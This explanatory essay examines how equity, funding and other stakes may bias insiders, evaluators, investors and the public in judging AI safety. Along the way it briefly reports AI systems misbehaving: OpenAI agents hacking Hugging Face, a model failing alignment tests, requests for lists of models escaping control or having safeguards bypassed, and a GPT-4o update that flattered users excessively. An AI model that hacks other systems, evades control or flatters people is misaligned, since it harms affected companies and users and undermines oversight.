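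Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and should have. Gizmodo noted that his signature was reportedly on some documents containing such provisions. After the agreements became public, OpenAI released most former employees from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement although he expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity, most of what he owned. He said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. His willingness to give up that much money is strong evidence that he meant it, though not that he was right. The beliefs of those who signed are much harder to know. Some may have had serious doubts, while others may have had no complaint and no reason to give up their equity.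 The public could infer almost nothing about the safety of OpenAI's models from their silence, but didn't know this because the agreements were secret.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for better whistleblower protections. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they feared the consequences of speaking.

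### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped OpenAI investigate an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

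Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the hack. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR had been his job. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

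In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model. They also said the dismissals had made remaining staff afraid to speak.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whose account is closer to the truth. Both the company and the people it fired have reputations to protect. A company whose models can break into other companies' systems also has good reason to control who learns how its own systems work. Whichever account is right, the firings may discourage colleagues from talking to outside auditors, because an employee who believes that an awkward conversation could end their career has a reason to avoid it.

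The law would probably not protect them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Bullock, a specialist in AI law, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who report a problem to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He thought this was probably the right rule, and declined to judge the dismissals before more facts emerged.

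Staff in these episodes had reasons to keep quiet. That does not show they were hiding a belief that the models were dangerous, and the three who lost their jobs responded by publishing a four-page letter.

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Staff were waiting for a tender offer that would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that offer at risk.

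Employees may have signed the letter for the money, without holding any distorted belief. They may also have signed out of loyalty, or under pressure from colleagues who could see who had signed. But many may have judged the situation reasonably. The board gave them almost no evidence for its decision, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the company seemed about to collapse. Someone who cared only about safety could have concluded that moving the whole staff to Microsoft would make things worse.

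Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman, also signed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. His shares were at risk when he voted to remove Altman, so money alone can't easily explain why he changed sides.

One early count found lower support for the letter among researchers who had written an OpenAI paper on interpreting the inner workings of AI models. Five of the nine who still worked at the company had signed. If each had independently had a 90 percent chance of signing, the probability of five or fewer signatures would be less than 1 percent. But somebody chose to examine this group after the letter appeared, and colleagues don't decide independently. If the pattern is real, it suggests that an employee's field of work mattered as well as their shares.

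The letter was also about who should run OpenAI, not how dangerous its models were. A better test of the financial explanation would compare long-serving staff who had shares to sell with new recruits who had none.

### Staff who acted against their financial interest

Shares do not reliably silence or reassure employees, since by 2026 many with large holdings had criticised their employers in public. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and attacked its safety practices, and how several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

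In the same year, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to "pace the frontier", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter themselves, which reduced the risk of signing it. The signatories were a minority of the companies' staff, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees.

Employees have also opposed their own executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff pressed the company to explain its links to the group at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June, OpenAI said publicly that no outside political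 group spoke for it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten days later, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become a distraction.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with this reversal. They probably contributed, but the second donation had been due in the first quarter, so it was already late by the May meeting. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 in July to a rival group that supports stricter safety rules.

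Wealth may have made this easier. Curi reports that companies compete for a small number of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this competition gives the researchers great leverage over their employers. A researcher who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose a job, while one whose shares are still locked up, or who is easier to replace, may be more cautious.

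OpenAI itself also gave up income for a safety reason. Reuters reported that it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The people who ran the tests and those who acted on the results presumably owned shares, but they still reached an unwelcome conclusion. However, OpenAI was already facing criticism over hacks by its agents, so releasing a model that had done badly in tests could have harmed the company more than delaying it.

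All this evidence comes from people who spoke up or decisions that became public. It shows that a personal or financial stake doesn't always override doubts, but not how many employees with the same information stayed quiet or talked themselves out of their doubts.

### The case for paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed a simple way to weaken the financial motive. His post, *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, makes an argument that can be set out in five steps:

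1. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares.
2. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. An evaluator who raises the alarm therefore risks losing a large amount of money.
4. A risk of that size can distort what evaluators conclude or report.
5. Companies could remove it by paying evaluators the same amount in cash.

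Job advertisements support the claim that evaluators own shares, which is hard to dispute. It is less certain that raising an alarm would cost them money, because a disaster would also lower the share price. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in shares, a delay would reduce their value by $1 million, or 10 percent, and a disaster would make them worthless. Releasing the model would cost the evaluator more on average than delaying it only if the chance of disaster were above 10 percent, and the public might consider even a 1 percent chance far too high.

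In the experiments described earlier, financial stakes had a modest effect that was clearest when evidence was vague, as evidence about the dangers of AI often is. Scholl later argued, similarly, that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are ambiguous.

Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares would mainly remove the link between their wealth and the company's share price. Some conflict of interest would remain, because a cash salary also comes from the employer and ends with the job.

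### Objections to cash pay

One objection is that an evaluator's warning is more believable if the evaluator owns shares, because colleagues may take it more seriously from someone who will lose money along with them. The table uses invented figures to show how this could work. It assumes that, before the evaluator reports, the AI model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

| | Evaluator paid in shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
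|---|---|---|
| Warns if the model is dangerous | 40% | 80% |
| Warns if the model is safe | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 69% | 47% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 6% | 2% |

With these numbers, a warning from the shareholder is more convincing, but the shareholder misses 60 percent of dangerous models, while the evaluator paid in cash misses 20 percent. A company that wants to catch dangerous models should prefer the evaluator paid in cash and check that evaluator's warnings for false alarms.

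Scholl replied that a company should act on an evaluator's estimate, and that if its response depends on how much the evaluator sacrificed, its system for managing risk is broken. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed, but did not expect AI companies to have systems that good. The commenter also worried that separate pay could make evaluators seem like outsiders and so easier for colleagues to ignore, but still concluded that companies should pay them in cash.

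Cost is a weaker objection because few employees evaluate risks. Another commenter estimated that mid-level researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. Doing the same for 50 risk evaluators would cost about $28 million.

Evaluators paid in cash instead of equity would be harder to keep content. By Wilson's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose from $58 billion to $900 billion in little more than a year. An evaluator who had accepted cash of equal value at the start would have watched colleagues become many times richer. Safety work could then lose good people to teams that make models more capable.

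The proposal also depends on who counts as an evaluator. If it covers only the people who run tests, executives with far more shares can still overrule them. Extending it to everyone with influence over releases would include the founders, whose wealth is mostly company stock. One commenter suggested "windfall equity" that would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would align evaluators' interests better with the public's, but someone without the same conflict of interest would have to decide when AI had met those conditions.

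### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. When he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he published an unusually detailed account of his reasons and possible biases, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025). In it, he wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought he could do more good inside Anthropic than outside it.

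Carlsmith expected his new job to affect his judgement. He might come to rely on the salary, hesitate to push for decisions that would lower the value of his shares, or absorb the views of the people around him. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the job or bear a fall in the shares' value. But he refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because they might turn out to be right.

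Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was willing to take shares at all. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, and said he valued the money for donations, his family and the freedom to fund his own work. He decided to take the shares for now and consider giving them up later.

He also distinguished between two problems that cash pay is meant to solve. The first is that shares may bias an employee's estimate of a risk. The second is that even an employee with an accurate estimate may prefer a decision that is good for shareholders and bad for the world. The evaluator with $10 million in shares could correctly put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and still gain by recommending release. Training people to reason better would help with the first problem but not the second.

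An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that shares contributed only "a tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on their thinking. They worried more about their social circle, their status and the wish not to hurt colleagues' feelings. Someone else replied that people can't observe all the influences on their own decisions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments lend that reply some support, because the auditors in them believed their own biased valuations. But the employee may be right that the social pressures are greater, in which case paying staff in cash instead of shares would leave most of the bias in place.

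Carlsmith's published views give outsiders a baseline they lack for most employees. If he becomes less worried, they can check whether he cites new evidence or only seems to find the old arguments less convincing.

### Pledging shares to charity

Some employees have promised to give away much of their equity. One Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's essay that they had made a legally binding pledge to donate half their shares and expected to donate most of the rest. The company matches such donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter.

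A pledge to donate shares to charity reduces what the employee personally loses if the share price falls, but it also gives them a charitable reason to want the price to rise. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares pledges half, and the company contributes matching shares worth $15 million. A 10 percent fall in the price would cost the employee $500,000 instead of $1 million, but it would cost the charities $2 million. If the employee values a dollar given to charity at more than 25 cents of their own money, they have more reason to care about the share price than before the pledge.

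So a pledge shifts the financial motive from personal gain to helping others, and a generous match can make that motive stronger. It is less clear whether it distorts beliefs as much as personal gain does. Thaler found no motivated reasoning about good news that helped only other people. But his participants had done nothing to help those people, while a donor may take pride in the gift. It may also be easier to excuse a risky decision when the profits will pay for vaccines.

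Donating shares removes the financial motive only once the charity sells them, because until then both the donor and the charity do better if the company does. A pledge to donate that isn't legally binding weakens that motive even less, because the donor can still change their mind.

Some conflicts of interest would remain even if the people involved gave away their financial stakes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he argued that giving away all her equity would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife helped to run. He disclosed the conflict and took a role without authority over grants. The disclosure lets listeners discount his opinions, although they cannot tell from it by how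 much.

### Evaluators, funders and critics

People outside the companies have stakes too. The test for all of them is what they would lose by reaching the opposite conclusion.

| Who is judging | Loss from calling a model dangerous | Loss from calling it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with shares | Wealth and perhaps a job | Reputation, if harm follows |
| Outside evaluator | Future access to models | Reputation, if harm follows |
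| Safety group whose donor owns AI shares | Possibly the donor's goodwill | Part of its reason to exist |
| Career critic | Little | Donations, audience and reputation |

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back and would then have little to publish. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate for six days, and critics complained that METR had too little time and access, according to Nolan. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would let outside groups such as METR verify its safety practices. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes a financial conflict of interest but not its dependence on the companies for access.

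Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access can bias evaluations even if every evaluator is honest. If a company invites back those whose earlier reports were mild, it will end up with lenient evaluators. A similar selection effect occurs in hiring, where an engineer with several job offers tends to join the company they have overrated. A law that gave evaluators a right of access, or let someone other than the company choose them, would address both this selection and the pressure on evaluators to soften their reports.

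Funders' conflicts of interest can bias AI safety groups in two directions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances many such groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested in the company. A group that depends on these donors might hesitate to attack Anthropic. But the donors support these groups because they already believe that AI is dangerous, and a group that concluded otherwise would struggle to justify its funding. Groups funded this way are therefore likely to be too worried about AI in general and too gentle with Anthropic, although nobody has measured either effect. The same concern will apply to charities that receive shares from Anthropic's employees.

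Critics who have built careers on warning about AI also have reputations, salaries and friendships that depend on the danger being real. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move said that AI pessimists can also be biased by having friends who all agree, but thought it reasonable to hold company staff to a higher standard because their product could be so destructive. That is a good reason to demand more care from the staff, though it doesn't make the pessimists' views more credible.

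Critics' financial stakes are usually much smaller than $43.9 million, though even a modest salary can matter a lot to someone with no other income. Critics also get poor feedback on their predictions, because a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against one happening in the next 20 years. It is also only weak evidence for a company's claim that its models are safe. Critics who say in advance what would change their minds deserve more trust than those who don't, whatever they are paid.

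Some warnings from inside AI companies may be marketing, since a product powerful enough to threaten humanity can seem worth buying. But people who dismiss both alarm and reassurance as self-serving have stopped learning from what insiders say, much like the investors who dismissed all criticism as "FUD".

### What surveys of experts show

In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 members of the public. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

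Among the experts, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. If the two groups were the same size, the correlation between working at a university and distrusting the companies would be about 0.2. The difference could arise because jobs in industry make people more trusting, because distrustful researchers avoid those jobs, or because company staff know of precautions that academics have not seen.

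AI experts disagree about the gravest risks. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5 percent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many of these researchers work in the field they consider so dangerous, which shows that a career in AI doesn't require believing it is safe. However, only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

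Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that those least concerned about AI safety were also the least familiar with its basic ideas. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments for AI risk may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them.

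A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought together 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

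None of these surveys compared people who owned AI shares with similar people who did not, so they can't isolate the effect of a financial stake. Nor can they show which group is biased, since nobody knows the true risk of extinction. Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. This is some evidence for the experts' judgement about AI's capabilities, but little evidence about whether those capabilities will prove fatal.

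## Investors and the public as judges of AI companies' safety claims

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risk factors, the dangers it had to disclose to buyers, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, a rival AI developer that had listed in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors.

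Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic's record initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for retail investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). The shares cost $83 and ended their first day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) noted that they rose even though worries about AI had pushed the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows that day.

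Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) adds in its headline that investors bought the shares "anyway". Their purchase is very weak evidence that they didn't believe the warning.

### Why extinction barely affects a share price

Suppose an investor is choosing between an Anthropic share and a government bond. If there is no catastrophe, they expect the share to be worth $110 in a year and the bond to pay $104. A catastrophe, which has probability p, would make both worthless. The average value of the share is then $110 × (1 − p), the average value of the bond is $104 × (1 − p), and the ratio between them is

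110(1 − p) / 104(1 − p) = 110/104 ≈ 1.06

The probability of catastrophe, p, cancels out when an investor compares the share with the bond. An investor who puts p at 20 percent values the share at $88 and the bond at $83.20, and so prefers the share by the same proportion as someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible.

Someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to spend more now and save less. If enough people did this, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore argued in 2023 that low long-term rates were evidence that markets expected neither extinction nor an AI-driven boom soon. If savers want an average return of 2 percent, and p is the chance of catastrophe each year, the interest rate r must satisfy (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.02. A 10 percent chance each year would push the rate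 above 13 percent. But a 10 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year, which would raise the rate from 2 to about 2.5 percent. Changes in government borrowing or expected growth could easily hide an effect of that size.

People may buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes a model in which investors use these shares as partial insurance against AI taking over their work. In the model, a 1 percent chance of a "singularity", in which AI produces enormous growth, makes AI shares about twice as expensive relative to their dividends as other shares.

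In the same model, p may not cancel exactly, because extinction is most likely in the futures where AI is most powerful, which are also the futures where AI shares would pay the most. Suppose an AI boom has a 50 percent chance of happening. A bond pays $100 in either case, while an AI share pays $200 in a boom and $50 otherwise, or $125 on average. If one boom in ten ends in extinction, the averages fall to $95 for the bond and $115 for the share, so the share is worth 1.21 bonds instead of 1.25. A 5 percent chance of extinction therefore lowers the share's relative value by about 3 percent, which nobody could detect in a share that rose 17 percent in a day.

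The first-day rise also results partly from how banks set the offer price. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said that individual investors' money is "less sensitive to price" than institutions' money, which lets banks charge more (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). If he is right, individual investors are also less likely than institutions to avoid shares that are too expensive given their risk.

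### Smaller dangers that a price can reflect

A share price can reflect dangers that would hurt the company without collapsing the economy. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an incident that would cost Anthropic 60 percent of its value through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A share that would otherwise be worth $100 should then sell for about $97. Ortutay reported that Anthropic told investors a serious accident at any frontier AI company could provoke this kind of reaction.

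Analysts discussed such dangers before the listing. In an interview with Lauricella, *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes talked about AI models going rogue and local opposition to data centres. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on its governance, including how much control its founders might keep. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. A low share price could therefore mean that investors expect the company to be careless, or that they expect its caution to reduce its profits.

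Share prices can be more informative when they move suddenly after an incident. In an event study, researchers compare a share's return around the incident with the return they would expect given how the rest of the market moved. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21 percent after AI incidents at five US financial firms. Five firms are too few for a reliable average, since four losses of 5 percent and one of 85 percent would give the same result. The method can also be biased, and in research on cyberattacks, average losses that look highly significant can stop being so once researchers correct for this.

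Even a large fall in a company's share price may have little to do with public safety. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a telescope. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, not that the chatbot was dangerous.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the danger in advance. Companies that disclose more risks may also have less serious incidents, or they may be larger, so that any one incident matters less to them.

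### Whose losses count as risk factors

A company must disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Harm to other people therefore counts only if it could cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues tested what this rule leaves out by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with the risk factors that the companies involved filed before and after each incident. They used two AI models to classify the incidents and filings, and a human who checked samples mostly agreed with the results.

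In half the cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk behind an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind search engine changes that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent.

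Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, a higher share than any other large company in the study. Yet its finance chief told the public that a car using Full Self-Driving was 10 times safer. Tesla's lawyers and its finance chief may have had the same information, but the lawyers had to protect the company from investor lawsuits.

Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely update their filings after an incident. Only 1 percent of incidents led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved, and companies reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents. The study could not include companies that were not yet publicly traded, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than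 any publicly traded company except Alphabet.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He argues that the company described AI's risks to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. In the filing, Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned their loss of skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover those harms. He has a stake in the proposal because he created a register of AI harms that would help to fill such a document, but anyone can check his complaint against the filing.

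### The case for frank risk factors

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent Anthropic four pages of questions on 27 October and asked for answers within a week. Dina reported that Warren asked how the company could ensure that its technology would not threaten humanity's existence, and how it would justify a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, adds that Warren asked whether the company's safety controls kept pace with its models' abilities. She also asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

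An outsider could check the answer about revenue, but nobody could verify a promise that a future model will not threaten humanity, so asking for one mainly invites reassurance. More usefully, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies that same day for a list of known incidents in which a model escaped control or someone bypassed its safeguards. They also wanted notice of new incidents within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. A company could leave an incident off the list, but an employee or a victim might expose the omission.

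The main argument for frank risk factors in a filing is that misleading ones can expose a company to legal liability. The State of AI, a small news site, points out that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for years with little downside, because its willingness to name the danger was part of its brand. In a filing, the same words are a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy shares, and they make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

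However, companies face more liability for leaving risks out than for listing too many. If every company lists a danger, investors can't use the disclosures to tell which companies are most exposed to it. By 2025, 72 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 index named AI as a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. They report that companies that disclosed a cybersecurity risk were once more likely to suffer a breach later. That link weakened after the federal securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies then disclosed the risk whether or not they were exposed to it.

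More specific rules might help. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are important enough to report, as it has done for cybersecurity. Companies would then have to disclose incidents that had already happened as well as possible risks.

Frankness can also harm a company. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic warned investors that its own statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". If politicians and courts treat a disclosed danger as an admission of guilt, other companies will start describing their risks more vaguely.

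### Whether disclosing a conflict of interest corrects for it

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, even though it is meant to let listeners discount what they hear. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar only briefly from a distance, and received advice from other participants who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. When advisers had this conflict of interest, the researchers disclosed it to only some of the estimators.

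| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but that was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict. Advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have raised their figures because they expected estimators to lower them.

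Later experiments identified conditions that change the effect of disclosure:

- Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosure made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.
- Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure worked better when investors could pay to punish advisers.
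- Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it.

These experiments involved strangers and small payments, so they are only a rough guide to AI companies. Someone reading a system card feels little pressure to please the people who wrote it. But the reader has the same difficulty as the estimators in deciding how much to discount what they are told, and can't check the answer afterwards as one could by opening the jar. Disclosing that a safety team owns shares may help most if it embarrasses the company into paying that team in cash.

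### What opinion polls show

Most people own no AI shares directly and know little about how AI companies test their models. In a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Among Republicans, 50 percent were more concerned than excited, as were 51 percent of Democrats.

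Party identity therefore can't explain much of this concern. It seems to matter more for whom people trust. In another Pew survey that year, 54 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A Republican was president, so the gap may reflect views of the government more than views of AI.

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and so had no obvious reason to seek this result.

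The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing AI far more capable than humans, surveyed 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The result deserves as much caution as a company's survey of its own customers, because it served the institute's aims and because people can easily agree that a product should be proven safe when the question does not mention what they would give up.

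People who use AI trust it more. In the Gallup survey, 31 percent of adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46 percent of those who used it. As with robotaxi riders, either experience or self-selection could explain this. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can learn how often it gets facts wrong, but they learn almost nothing about whether a future model could help build a weapon.

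Opposition to AI also isn't always a judgement about its safety. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed both AI researchers and their opponents, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that people feel they have no say in a gamble with their jobs and perhaps their lives. She thought many of them would accept that Waymo's cars might be a little safer or that ChatGPT helps them write emails, but that they didn't think such benefits justified the risks that AI companies' own leaders describe. An Anthropic engineer may find the same risk more acceptable because they get far more of the reward.

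Pew and Gallup did not break these results down by ownership of AI shares, so the results can't show whether shareholders are less worried than other people.

### Savers who own AI companies without choosing them

Index funds hold shares in every company on a list, so people who save for retirement through them can become part-owners of an AI company without deciding to. Index funds and 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts many American employers offer, could soon include Anthropic, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026). In June, Warren had warned that changes to index funds could expose retirees and small investors to SpaceX's risks, according to *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

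Such a stake is usually small. If Anthropic made up 2 percent of a $200,000 pension, a 10 percent fall in its shares would cost the saver $400, compared with more than $4 million for an employee with the average holding. Many savers won't know they own the shares, so the stake can't motivate them.

Small stakes can matter when people pay attention to them. In an experiment published in 2019, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly gave some of 1,345 Israeli voters shares worth about $50 to $100 and encouraged them to trade. Voters who received shares became 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace negotiations. The researchers found signs that these voters had learned about the economic costs of conflict through owning shares, so the change may have come more from learning than from wishful thinking.

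Index funds would allow a similar test for AI. Researchers could tell a random half of savers how much of Anthropic they own, then ask everyone to estimate the chance of a serious accident involving its models. Because the halves would be chosen at random, self-selection could not explain a difference in their estimates. If the informed half gave lower estimates without having learned anything else about the company, wishful thinking would be a plausible explanation.

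### Users who are attached to a chatbot

A chatbot's users may have a more personal stake in it than the company's shareholders do. Some rely on it for work, and others confide in it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

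Users can prefer a version of an AI model that its maker considers less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. Users in its trials had liked the update, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days and acknowledged that such flattery could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. Users can judge how pleasant a conversation is better than testers can, but they may not notice when it is encouraging a bad decision.

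Experiments reported in 2025 by Myra Cheng and colleagues suggest the same. They studied 1,604 people who received AI advice about personal conflicts. Flattering advice made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated it more highly and trusted the AI model more. The researchers measured trust in the advice rather than beliefs about danger, so it is only a guess that attached users would also dismiss a bad safety report. It is a reasonable guess, though, because the consumers described earlier resisted bad news about a favourite brand.

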